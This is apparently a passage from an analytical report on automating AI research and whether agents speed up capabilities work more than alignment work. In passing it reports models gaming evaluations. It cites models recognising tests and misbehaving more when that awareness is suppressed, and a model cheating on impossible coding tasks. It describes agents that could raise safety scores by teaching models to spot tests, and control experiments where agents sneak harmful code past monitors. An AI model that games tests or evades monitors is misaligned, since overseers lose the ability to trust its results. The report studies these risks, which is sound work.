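| Model | Attacks that succeeded before | Attacks that succeeded after | Rounds that produced an improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 81% | 17% | 2 |
| Ministral | 100% | 28% | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 99% | 38% | 3 |
| Safin | 65% | 43% | 1 |

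The average fell from 86% to 31%. Against GPT-5.6-Luna, the best of the four leading commercial and open models tested, 57% of the attacks succeeded. ReSI also did better than the earlier automated agent for safety training in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026). But Ministral's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 71% to 66%. These results come from single runs, so small differences may be noise.

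Zheng and colleagues call their method recursive only in a limited sense. The search procedure and the tests stay the same in every round, and the agent directing the research was GPT-4o, a 2024 model that chose among training methods people had given it. Nothing in the loop makes the agent better at research, whereas Bowkis and colleagues' plan relies on each generation of agents being more capable than the last. An old model with good tests can still do useful safety work, but ReSI stopped after one to three successful rounds because no new recipe passed the tests. At that point, attackers were still succeeding between 17% and 43% of the time.

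### Where the errors enter

Bowkis and colleagues argued in May 2026, before the August study or ReSI, that honest agents could still produce a safety assessment that is convincing but badly wrong. Chen and colleagues accept that this could happen with research that is hard to judge. They picked their ten failures partly because a benchmark, rather than a fallible person, decides whether a fix works.

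The overall safety assessment has no such benchmark. A developer can't put a powerful model in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal about the real danger. Experts can disagree about that judgement, and people may get it wrong in systematic ways. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors both in judging individual studies and in combining them into one estimate.

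An AI agent can make odd mistakes in a single study. For example, it might give a test for scheming a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, and a reviewer might not think to check for it.

Studies that are individually sound can still mislead when researchers combine them. Suppose a developer starts out thinking that the next agent is as likely to be scheming as not, then reads ten papers, each of which would halve the odds on its own. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 1,024, a probability of about 0.1%. If they all rest on the same assumption and provide no more evidence than one paper would, the probability is still 33%. Using agents to do the research makes this mistake more likely because copies of one model have the same training and tend to have the same blind spots. Agents also produce far more studies,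 which makes the connections between studies harder to find.

Human researchers make errors too, and Leike's answer was that people would have to judge research no matter who produced it. Bowkis and colleagues reply that errors will be harder to catch in research done by AI. Developers train agents on human approval, so the agents learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, and most of the remaining mistakes are ones that reviewers miss. Agents may also come to rely on arguments that no human can follow.

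Later experiments normally correct scientists' bad judgement. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 led them to give up the idea. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't count on this, because a developer might discover its mistake only after deploying a misaligned system.

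That argument is stronger for very powerful systems than for those of 2026. In September 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, and admitted that its testing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The substitutes had missed something important, as Bowkis and colleagues would predict. But the company found out while its models were still weak enough for the damage to be limited, and it added new tests. If the gaps between generations stay small, developers may get more warnings like this before a mistake becomes catastrophic, though they would still need enough time to act on each one.

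The successes on known failures therefore leave the harder task largely untested. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues asked their agents to write an overall safety assessment. Agents also have no benchmark to optimise against when a failure is new or very rare. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so half-hour training runs on fixed tests would miss them.

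Still, agents that handle the measurable work would leave people more time for the rest. In the 24-month example, research and engineering take 15 months. Suppose agents do half of that work 20 times as fast, because benchmarks can score it, while the other half consists of judgements that take as long as before. The 15 months would shrink to about eight, a speed-up of 1.9. That is enough if AI progress speeds up by a factor of 1.3, but not quite enough at 1.5. If the pace doubles, the speed-up would have to be fivefold.

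To do better, developers would need agents they can trust with the judgements. They could train agents on similar tasks that people can grade and hope the skill carries over, but this is hard to confirm when nobody can grade the real task. They could also break each judgement into smaller ones, but some of these will still be matters of opinion, and existing methods don't handle pieces of evidence that share assumptions.

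Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying these methods on questions where somebody already knows the answer. Researchers could measure how much a method helps non-experts judge problems that only experts can judge unaided. They could also give agents the notes from a finished project that is too recent to be in their training data, and see whether they reach the right conclusions. Both would make part of the problem scorable, and the August study suggests that agents are already good at improving scores.

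## Which research skills help capabilities more than safety

Agents could fix known alignment failures because a program scored every attempt. Safety researchers can score much less of their work this way than capabilities researchers, who can score most of what they try to improve. A skill that depends on scores will therefore speed up capabilities research more, even if both groups use the same agents.

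Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, a distinction they take from Leike. A crisp task has a result that experts can verify and agree on, such as a proof or a working program. In a fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper implies, reasonable experts may disagree about whether an answer is good. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research contains more fuzzy tasks because capabilities researchers can usually measure what they want directly. Capabilities researchers can train a model, test it on a benchmark, change the training and try again. Alignment researchers usually have to infer what they want to know from indirect measurements.

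### Skill by skill

Nobody has measured how much each skill speeds up each kind of research, so the table rests on what the work involves.

| Skill | Research that gains more | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and optimising training code | Capabilities | Easy to check, and worth most to whoever trains the largest models |
| Running large experiments | Capabilities | Capabilities teams run most of the large jobs, though compute limits how many |
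| Tuning against a score | Capabilities, by a wide margin | Benchmarks cover most capabilities but only known safety failures |
| Designing experiments | Capabilities, slightly | A later test usually exposes a bad design |
| Reading ambiguous results | Safety | Safety researchers often can't run the test that would settle the matter |
| Choosing questions | Neither clearly | Good choices save compute for one and scarce researchers' time for the other |
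| Reasoning without a known right answer | Safety | Much of alignment depends on it, though the results are hard to check |

Suppose agents make a training program run twice as fast. A developer gets twice as much training from the same chips, a compute multiplier of two, but a safety team whose experiment takes half an hour on one chip saves 15 minutes. Skill at writing ordinary experiment code helps both about equally, because both have to write it.

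OpenAI's agents can already do part of the work of running large experiments, though they are much better at monitoring training runs than launching them. Safety teams benefit from this help when they have to retrain a full-sized model to check whether a safeguard still works, but they do this less often than capabilities teams train models.

Tuning against a score is the skill that most favors capabilities over safety. Even where safety researchers have good benchmarks, Chen and colleagues note that people have to choose new ones for each model, because the old tests are too easy for more capable models. Capability benchmarks also become too easy, but a developer can usually write harder problems with known answers. It is harder to write a test for a kind of deception that nobody has seen.

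The balance shifts toward safety when results are ambiguous. A capabilities researcher who can't tell whether a new method helped can often run it again at a larger scale. But a safety researcher who retrains a model to stop it hiding mistakes may not be able to tell whether it has become honest or just better at hiding them, however many times she repeats the test. An agent that could reliably tell the difference would help her more than it would help a capabilities researcher.

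An agent that chooses research questions well would help capabilities teams a lot, because they are short of compute and can't test most of their ideas. If its choices raise the share of tested ideas that work from one in ten to one in five, the company finds twice as many improvements with the same machines. Safety teams would also gain a lot, since Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research among the alignment tasks that people judge poorly.

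### A forecast by research area

Jan Wehner, in *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will speed up tenfold, making ten years' progress in one, before most areas of safety research do. If capabilities research sped up in 2030 and alignment research two years later, the gap would be far more dangerous than if the order were reversed.

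He rated five capabilities areas and five safety areas from 1 to 10 on seven features that make research easier to speed up: short tasks, routine engineering, plentiful public data, clear feedback, a shortage of labour rather than compute, little danger from scheming AI, and a commercial incentive. He averaged his ratings with those of three AI systems, giving his own more weight. Feedback and compute counted most in the total.

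| Research area | Kind | Clear feedback | Short of labour rather than compute | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) | Capabilities | 7.5 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| Efficiency of training and running models | Capabilities | 9.1 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| Producing and selecting training data | Capabilities | 6.0 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Post-training (further training of a finished base model) | Capabilities | 7.4 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
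| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Safety | 3.6 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| AI control (preventing harm from a model that may be misaligned) | Safety | 4.4 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | Safety | 3.9 | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| Better methods for pre-training (the first stage of training) | Capabilities | 7.5 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| Scalable oversight (helping people supervise work they can't check unaided) | Safety | 3.9 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
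| Alignment theory | Safety | 1.4 | 10.0 | 4.0 |

The capabilities areas average 6.4 and the safety areas 5.2. These scores predict which areas will speed up more, but not by how much. Wehner spent only about a week on them, and small differences, such as the 0.3 between post-training and dangerous-capability tests, mean little.

The two features he weighted most nearly cancel out. Clearer feedback raises the capabilities average by about 1.2 points relative to safety, and the need for compute lowers it by about 1.1. Most of the overall lead for capabilities comes from features he weighted less, namely routine engineering, the danger of scheming and commercial incentives. The forecast is therefore sensitive to how much compute holds back capabilities research. If he doubled the weight on compute, the lead would shrink from 1.2 points to about 0.15. METR's central estimate for Anthropic implies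 that compute was not a very tight limit there in 2026, which is some reason to trust his ordering.

One reader objected that Wehner was wrong to treat task length as neutral, because longer tasks would soon slow capabilities research much more than safety research. Once AI systems can do most tasks that take a week, researchers who want to know whether a new model is better have to give it longer tasks and wait for the results. Many safety experiments would still take minutes or hours, because safety researchers already rely on short substitutes for tests they can't run.

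The commenter allowed for exceptions. Progress in pre-training can be measured quickly by how well a model predicts text, and efficiency work holds capability constant, so it doesn't need to measure capability. The objection therefore applies mainly to scaffolding, post-training and training data. If feedback in those three areas became as poor as it is in the average safety area, Wehner's gap would fall by about half. This would weaken the forecast considerably, but capabilities research would still be ahead.

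The same commenter thought Wehner's conclusion relied too much on scheming, because there is a good chance the AI systems doing the research won't be scheming. Wehner answered that removing scheming as a factor would not change the result. His numbers support this, since the gap only narrows to 0.9.

Another reader pointed out that the forecast assumes capabilities research needs less taste and creativity than safety research. All five capabilities areas concern improvements to today's language models, so they leave out breakthroughs like the transformer, the design behind those models. Wehner agreed that his forecast would matter much less if the next big advance came from a different kind of system. In that case capabilities research would also depend on rare insights, and agents that are good at tuning would speed it up less.

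Wehner also accepted a suggestion that some research benefits from a lot of mediocre work. A researcher testing monitors for AI agents can use thousands of examples in which an attacker hides a flaw in some code, even if each would fool only an amateur. Thousands of mediocre ideas for pre-training are of little use, because testing each one takes compute. Taking this into account would raise the scores of AI control and tests for dangerous capabilities.

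### The argument for an asymmetric speed-up

Lermen (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that automation will speed up capabilities, including dangerous ones, much more than alignment, which he calls an asymmetric speed-up. One reason he gives is that developers can train models directly on tasks with verifiable answers, so AI systems improve fastest at those tasks. The best model solved about 20% of the real software problems in SWE-bench Verified when the benchmark came out in 2024, and several models solved over 85% by early 2026. He thinks nothing similar exists for properties such as honesty or a model's willingness to let people correct it.

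He also argues that models can distort existing alignment scores because they can often tell when they are being tested. In a 2025 experiment he cites, Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to distinguish test transcripts from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, it would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview mentioned being tested in about 1% of transcripts, but probes that read signals inside the model found signs of this awareness in 29%. When researchers suppressed the signal, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

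A serious problem for automated alignment research is that an agent tuning a model against a safety score could raise the score by making the model better at recognising the test, and the agent and its supervisors might not notice. A mathematics score doesn't have this flaw, because a model that recognises a mathematics test still has to get the answers right.

Lermen adds that alignment researchers have to answer questions that capabilities researchers can ignore, such as what it means for a system to be aligned or what it should do when the people instructing it disagree. The problem is also circular, because people who can't read everything that agents produce will need trustworthy AI systems to check it, and those systems would have to come from alignment research.

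He acknowledges some evidence against the asymmetry. SAEBench, for example, scores one family of interpretability methods. Two later projects, the August study of ten alignment failures and the Shanghai laboratory's work on resisting attacks, show that researchers can score more safety work than his June paper suggests. Capability scores are also easier to fake than he implies, since some solutions that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests would have failed human review. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time by default. The two kinds of research therefore differ in degree, but the difference still favours capabilities, because a developer will usually find out from its customers if its model writes bad code.

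Lermen made an earlier version of this argument in *Why I don’t believe Superalignment will work*. He reasoned that AI will probably make much faster progress on capabilities than on understanding models or defending them against malicious instructions, because people have. This is weak evidence, since capabilities research has had far more people, money and compute.

One reply to that post gave what may be a better reason to expect a lag, which is that researchers have to check the agents' work. Suppose a study takes a researcher 100 hours by hand, and an agent can do it without her help. If she needs 30 hours to find the hidden mistakes, she gets only 3.3 times as much done, however fast the agent is. A capabilities researcher who can check the result with a one-hour benchmark doesn't have this limit. The commenter guessed that alignment research would speed up at most threefold, and might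 even slow down if reviewers missed mistakes. Another commenter replied that better tools, such as probes that flag likely fabrications, could make checking much faster. Nobody has measured how long checking takes in alignment research, but researchers could plant errors in agents' work and time how long experts take to find them.

### Engineering without judgement

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence of where agents fall short. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents could not look up the answers. Those researchers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

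One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate because the data have changed. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented chips for its experiments.

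The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but didn't help with the research. Nine of the 11 colleagues of the team who answered a question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

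The authors still clearly rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' opening ideas were reasonable and much like their own early ideas, but the agents struggled once those ideas ran into difficulty. The agent working on the alarm tried six approaches and dropped all of them within 14 hours, after small tests on artificial data. It had 110 hours left but never looked for a new approach. It wrote a paper concluding that no alarm of this kind could work, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

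The agents ran their own AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that human experts later found and never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one trial with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding software. It spent its whole budget in just over two days and used more realistic data, but made most of the same mistakes.

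The results suggest that poor judgement held these agents back much more than weak engineering skills. However, the sample is tiny, the graders knew that AI had written the papers, and developers have since released stronger models. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, and they say this may have influenced how they designed and interpreted the study. The team also required each agent to write a paper, which may have encouraged agents to present failures as findings.

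Neither question was about making AI more capable. Controlling a model's personality is partly a safety problem, and an alarm for failing models is a reliability tool. The study therefore can't show whether agents would do better on open-ended capabilities research. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much progress at the leading companies depends on answering open-ended questions and how much on steadily improving a known score. If most of it comes from improving known scores, agents with these weaknesses could speed up capabilities a great deal while doing little for the harder parts of alignment.

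The weakness may not last. If AI reviewers can recognise bad research, developers could use their scores to train agents to do better research, which would make part of judgement trainable. But both papers they assessed were bad, so the study doesn't show whether the reviewers can tell good research from bad or reject everything.

### Whether any skill helps only safety

Some people who want AI to do alignment research propose improving the skills it most lacks, such as philosophical reasoning, because they think these help safety more than capabilities. Others reply that the same weaknesses hold back both, since agents that reason badly about messy problems and become unreliable when there is no known answer are poor at both alignment research and inventing new training methods. On this view, fixing these weaknesses would also bring dangerous systems closer.

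Kirgis and colleagues found evidence for part of this reply. Their agents gave up too early and misread weak evidence, faults that would hurt a capabilities project just as much. Skills can also spread beyond their original purpose, as chain-of-thought prompting did. Training on logic puzzles has improved models' scores on unrelated mathematics tests. Nobody seems to have built an AI system that is good at philosophy but no better at other unclear problems.

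The reply shows that a skill is unlikely to help only safety, but some skills may still help safety more than capabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that judgement takes up half of an alignment researcher's time and a fifth of a capabilities researcher's. An AI that doubles the speed of judgement would let the alignment researcher get 1.33 times as much done, and the capabilities researcher 1.11 times.

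That advantage shrinks as agents take over the rest of the work. If agents have already made everything except judgement 20 times as fast, judgement takes up most of both researchers' remaining time. Doubling the speed of judgement then makes the alignment researcher 1.9 times as fast overall and the capabilities researcher 1.7 times as fast. Better judgement therefore favours safety most if it arrives before agents have automated the engineering, but in 2026 the automation of engineering came first.

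AI progress also depends on compute, which weakens the case against improving judgement. On Cotra's assumptions, making capabilities researchers 1.7 times as productive raises the overall pace of progress by only about 15%. The true figure for this skill would be higher, because good judgement also saves compute by avoiding experiments that would have failed. Even so, safety could speed up more than capabilities if safety researchers got 1.9 times as much done and their work did not have to wait for compute or for tasks that take a fixed amount of time.

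Lack of trust is a bigger obstacle to alignment research than agents' weakness at philosophy. A capabilities team can use an agent it doesn't trust, because it can test the agent's ideas on a benchmark, but an alignment team has no such check on an agent's philosophical arguments. Making agents more trustworthy might therefore help alignment research more than making them better at philosophy, and it would probably speed up capabilities less. It would still speed them up somewhat, since an agent that doesn't cheat is more useful to everyone.

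Some people doubt that a small project to improve AI judgement could speed up capabilities when companies are already spending billions on the same problem. They may be right, but then they have to explain why the project would succeed at a task those companies have found so difficult.

### Safety work that is mostly engineering

Agents can speed up some safety research before they have good judgement, because several areas of it consist largely of building and running things. Wehner rated how much research areas depend on routine engineering, giving 7.6 to tests for dangerous capabilities and 6.1 to both pre-training research and AI control. To test for a dangerous capability, researchers might set up a realistic computer network for a model to attack, then run the model many times. AI control researchers build monitors and have one group of agents try to get harmful code past them while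 another tries to catch it.

These areas also need less compute than most capabilities research, since a monitor can be useful without anyone training a large model. Where agents can do the engineering and people can easily check the results, safety teams may gain at least as much from them as capabilities teams do. This category also includes work on known failures, such as making models harder to trick into harmful answers. Carlsmith is also optimistic about alignment research that people can check with formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs, many of which computers can verify.

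Engineering skill alone still isn't enough in these areas. An agent that searches for a model's dangerous behaviour has to decide what to look for, how to set up the test and what a strange response means, and each choice affects how far people can trust the result. Clear feedback is also scarcer than one might expect in work that involves so much engineering, which is why Wehner gave tests for dangerous capabilities only 3.6 for it. If a model fails to break into a network, the model may be harmless, or the testers may not have found the prompts and tools that would have let it succeed.

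## Why AI developers put coding agents first

Agents became competent engineers before they became good judges of research, partly because AI companies worked on coding first. They did so because computers can check code, customers pay for it, and the companies need a lot of it. These reasons apply even without a plan to automate AI research, though OpenAI now has one.

### Work a computer can mark

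Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward. For coding, a developer gives the model a program with a known bug and tests that the program fails. The model tries many fixes, a computer runs the tests on each, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of fix that passed. Nobody has to read the attempts, so compute is the main limit on how often the developer can repeat this. A business plan can't be checked this way, because someone has to read it and two readers may disagree about it.

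Language models also came into use early in programming. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, attribute this to the structured nature of code and the large amount available for training.

Some research tasks are just as easy to mark. CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and scored nearly full marks 15 months later. High marks can overstate how good a model's code is, since code that passes its tests may still be hard for another engineer to build on. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all agreed.

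### What customers pay for

Amplifying (2026), which tracks the market for coding tools, estimates that Cursor, an AI code editor, has sales of roughly $4 billion a year and that GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, has 4.7 million paid seats. Neither figure comes from audited accounts.

Anthropic's total revenue was running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Coding is probably a large part of that, but the evidence is indirect. In September 2025, Anthropic's Economic Index, a study of what people do with Claude, found that people used the chat product heavily for coding, and that businesses using the models directly focused on coding even more. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Anthropic also reports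 that coding-agent activity appears in more than twice the share of projects it did in late 2025 on GitHub, the main site where programmers share their work.

### What the companies use themselves

AI companies are heavy users of their own coding agents. Most of the published figures are shares of code written by AI:

| Whose code | When | Share that AI wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Before February 2025 | Low single digits |
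| Microsoft | April 2025 | About 30% |
| Python functions by US programmers on GitHub | Study published January 2026 | About 29% |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Over 80% |
| Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 90% |

Fortune (2026) reported the Microsoft and GitHub figures, which are now old. It also quoted Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who wrote that AI now produced all of his code and that most of the industry would see similar numbers in the coming months. The latest Anthropic figure comes from the company's filing for a stock-market listing, as reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

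A high share of AI-written code doesn't imply a large gain in speed. Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that engineers whose code was 90% AI-written would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. The volume of code is even harder to interpret. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in code per engineer for the second quarter of 2026, and the rise had reached 45-fold by the third. Either the engineers became several times more productive within a few months or the average line became much less valuable, and probably both happened to some extent.

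Spending is a better sign of how much Anthropic values the agents. At the prices customers pay, the company's own use of Claude has cost more than its staff (excluding shares) every month since April 2026. That use grew more than 250-fold between January and September.

### OpenAI's research intern

According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set two deadlines in October 2025. By September 2026 the company would have AI that could help with research as well as an intern does, and by March 2028 it would have a stronger system able to work as a researcher. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first deadline "according to our measurements".

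OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The later goal is an automated researcher that advances both deep learning and alignment, still under human supervision, and neither goal is full recursive self-improvement.

The intern still needs a lot of help. Over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully, even though these were four-to-eight-hour tasks, much shorter than the few days in OpenAI's definition. High-level planning also made up very little of the text that agents produced. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim to have reached its goal, since interns need supervision too, but the claim is a self-assessment, based on OpenAI's own definition and measurements.

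### One skill with two uses

In early 2026, a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and a little text about the problem. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken a person two or three days. A bank whose servers crashed after an upgrade would pay for the same skill. Anthropic's product already speeds up its research, so it doesn't need a separate research agent for that.

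The main concern about coding agents is that a company competing to sell the best one also ends up with better research tools, whether or not it wanted them. The sales then pay for more research. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on compute, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. Anthropic has also committed $900.9 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing capacity.

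Anthropic presents this loop to investors as a strength. In its filing, it wrote that each version of Claude helps build the next, and that compute for internal use is "continuously accelerating our pace of development and further strengthening our leadership position". It conceded in the same filing that using AI to build its successors could pose a considerable safety risk.

Sales can help research only up to a point, because customers' agents run on chips that could otherwise run experiments, though the revenue pays for more compute later. How much the loop speeds up AI progress also depends on how much of the research a coding agent can do.

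### How much of research is coding

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks the work of a leading AI company into more than 60 tasks in six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Writing code belongs mainly to the building phase. Epoch AI also proposes a scale of automation from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI works with little or no human involvement.

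Anthropic rated its own research on this scale. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that in August 2026 Claude did most of the task from a high-level request, with a person supervising (level 4), in 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It did at least large chunks under close direction (level 3) in more than 90% of the work, and reached level 5 in none. If these ratings are right, coding agents already help well beyond the building phase. OpenAI's experience also suggests this. Its agents are good at fixing research infrastructure, and one team has stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments. However, the ratings don't measure how much faster the work gets done.

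Demirer and colleagues measured how much of a gain in coding reaches the finished product. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that edit code alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, since by 2026 many of the people who appeared not to use AI were using it privately. The gains shrank at almost every step towards a release:

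| What they counted | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues also found that new apps became more common in most of the four app marketplaces they studied, but the total use of new apps did not rise in any of them. They attribute this to the steps that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means more of one is a poor replacement for the other.

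That figure lowers Kwa's estimate of how much coding agents help a researcher. He found that a researcher who spends a third of her time coding would double her output if she could code eight times as fast. With an elasticity of 0.25 instead of the 1 he assumed, her output rises by a factor of only about 1.5. Other methods give similar numbers. OpenAI's staff implied an uplift of about 1.7 when they said what they would give up to keep their agents. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated 1.6 for Anthropic's researchers in spring 2026, when the researchers reported 4. Todd calculates that an uplift of 1.6 would speed up overall AI progress by a factor of about 1.2.

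Software releases are an imperfect model for research, though. Counting releases misses that each one can contain more than it used to. Experiment code often needs to run only once and never reaches a customer, so it may need less review. Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not carry over to other fields, and they could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads.

Review seems to limit AI companies too. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck and that its staff now produce far more ideas and tools than they can pursue. But METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has doubled, which on Cotra's assumptions would take at least four times the labour. An uplift of 1.5 is too small to explain such a speedup. If METR is right, either extra code replaces other work more easily in research than in public software, or Claude is speeding up a lot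 of work besides coding.

### The companies' defence and their critics

OpenAI defends the goal partly by arguing that "an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". It adds that such systems could help defend critical infrastructure against dangerous AI agents. But it admits that it doesn't know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that it cannot assume safety work will keep pace.

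Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic instead point to competition. They think more time would probably be good for the world, and expect that Anthropic would slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same. But they argue that a company pausing alone would only change who is in front, and that everyone could be less safe if the least cautious companies caught up. Altman and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, have argued that AI companies will pace themselves safely.

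Some of the sharpest criticism has come from inside the companies. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules in the same week that OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its work (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause while preparing to go public.

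Favaro and Clark's argument is a reasonable defence against the demand that one company stop alone, but a weaker defence of how fast the companies are moving. A company has many options between stopping and increasing internal use 250-fold in eight months, and some of them would not put it far behind. The filing also complicates the defence, since it presents the loop as a way to strengthen a lead, while Favaro and Clark worry about what happens if others gain one.

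### Whether a developer could sell one skill and hold back the other

If coding skill and research skill were separable, a developer could sell the first and leave the second undeveloped. Anthropic's tests show that they are separable to some degree in today's models. Its staff collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the model's suggestion with what the person had done. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time. For Claude Mythos Preview, about five months later, the figure was 64%.

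These were moments when the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Mythos Preview did far better than a skilled person on Anthropic's test of speeding up training code, where the goal and the scoring are fixed in advance. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make that code four times as fast. Kirgis and colleagues' agents showed a similar pattern. They did all of the engineering, but the original researchers rejected the papers they wrote.

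A developer may not be able to improve a model's coding without also improving its judgement, even though there is a gap between the two skills. Both improved over the same generations of models. Many of the moments in Anthropic's test involved problems like working out why a training run kept crashing, which is close to ordinary debugging. Customers will pay for an agent that can tell when it is on the wrong track, so a company that didn't train for this would sell a worse product.

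A developer could also leave AI research tasks out of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's list would help identify them, since some, such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, rarely come up in other software work. But much of the building phase is ordinary programming, and a model that learns to make programs run faster learns most of what it needs to speed up training code. The most direct evidence would come from training two copies of the same model, one with AI research tasks and one without, and comparing them on AI research and other software work. No developer appears to have published such a comparison.

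Training the product to refuse requests for help with AI research would stop some customers, including rival developers, from using it for that purpose, but the company could still keep a version for itself that doesn't refuse.

A company could limit in-house use without separating the skills. It could sell its best coding agent and cap how much its own researchers use it, which is easy to measure. But the cap would have to cover every model. When OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, other models took up about 85% of the training compute the restriction freed.

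## How developers divide automated research between safety and capabilities

AI companies have to decide how to divide their best agents among their own researchers, because chips are limited and a company may also cap internal use. The skills that speed up capabilities research can also speed up alignment research, but only if safety teams get enough agents and chips. Developers disclose very little about how they divide these resources.

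### What there is to divide

A team trying to stop a model from hiding its mistakes needs compute to run agents, and more compute to retrain the model and find out whether the agents' ideas work. A company could give the team many agents but little compute for experiments, which would leave it with hundreds of ideas it couldn't test.

The team also needs the newest model, both as a research tool and as something to study. OpenAI's agents got much better at research tasks within a few months in 2026, so a team limited to an old model would probably lose much of the benefit. Security measures can restrict access to the newest models. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, to make them harder to steal. Someone has to decide which safety researchers can use those clusters.

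Finally, people have to check the results, which takes longer for safety research than for work that a benchmark can score. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers could use the time saved by automating routine work to do more checking, but may spend it improving capabilities instead.

Anthropic's monitoring of its agents suggests how scarce human attention is. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, one of the company's systems flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for a second automated review, and people then see about 50 of them. If each case took an hour, the work would occupy little more than one full-time reviewer. Reviewing 50 may be enough if the automated review picks the right ones, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it does.

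### OpenAI's promise of a fifth

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to use over four years. Because the amount was fixed, its share of OpenAI's total would shrink as the company added compute. If the total had tripled every year, 20% of the 2023 total would have been about 7% of the total in 2024, 2% in 2025 and less than 1% in 2026. The promised amount may have been larger than these figures suggest, because "secured" could include chips that OpenAI had contracted for but not yet received.

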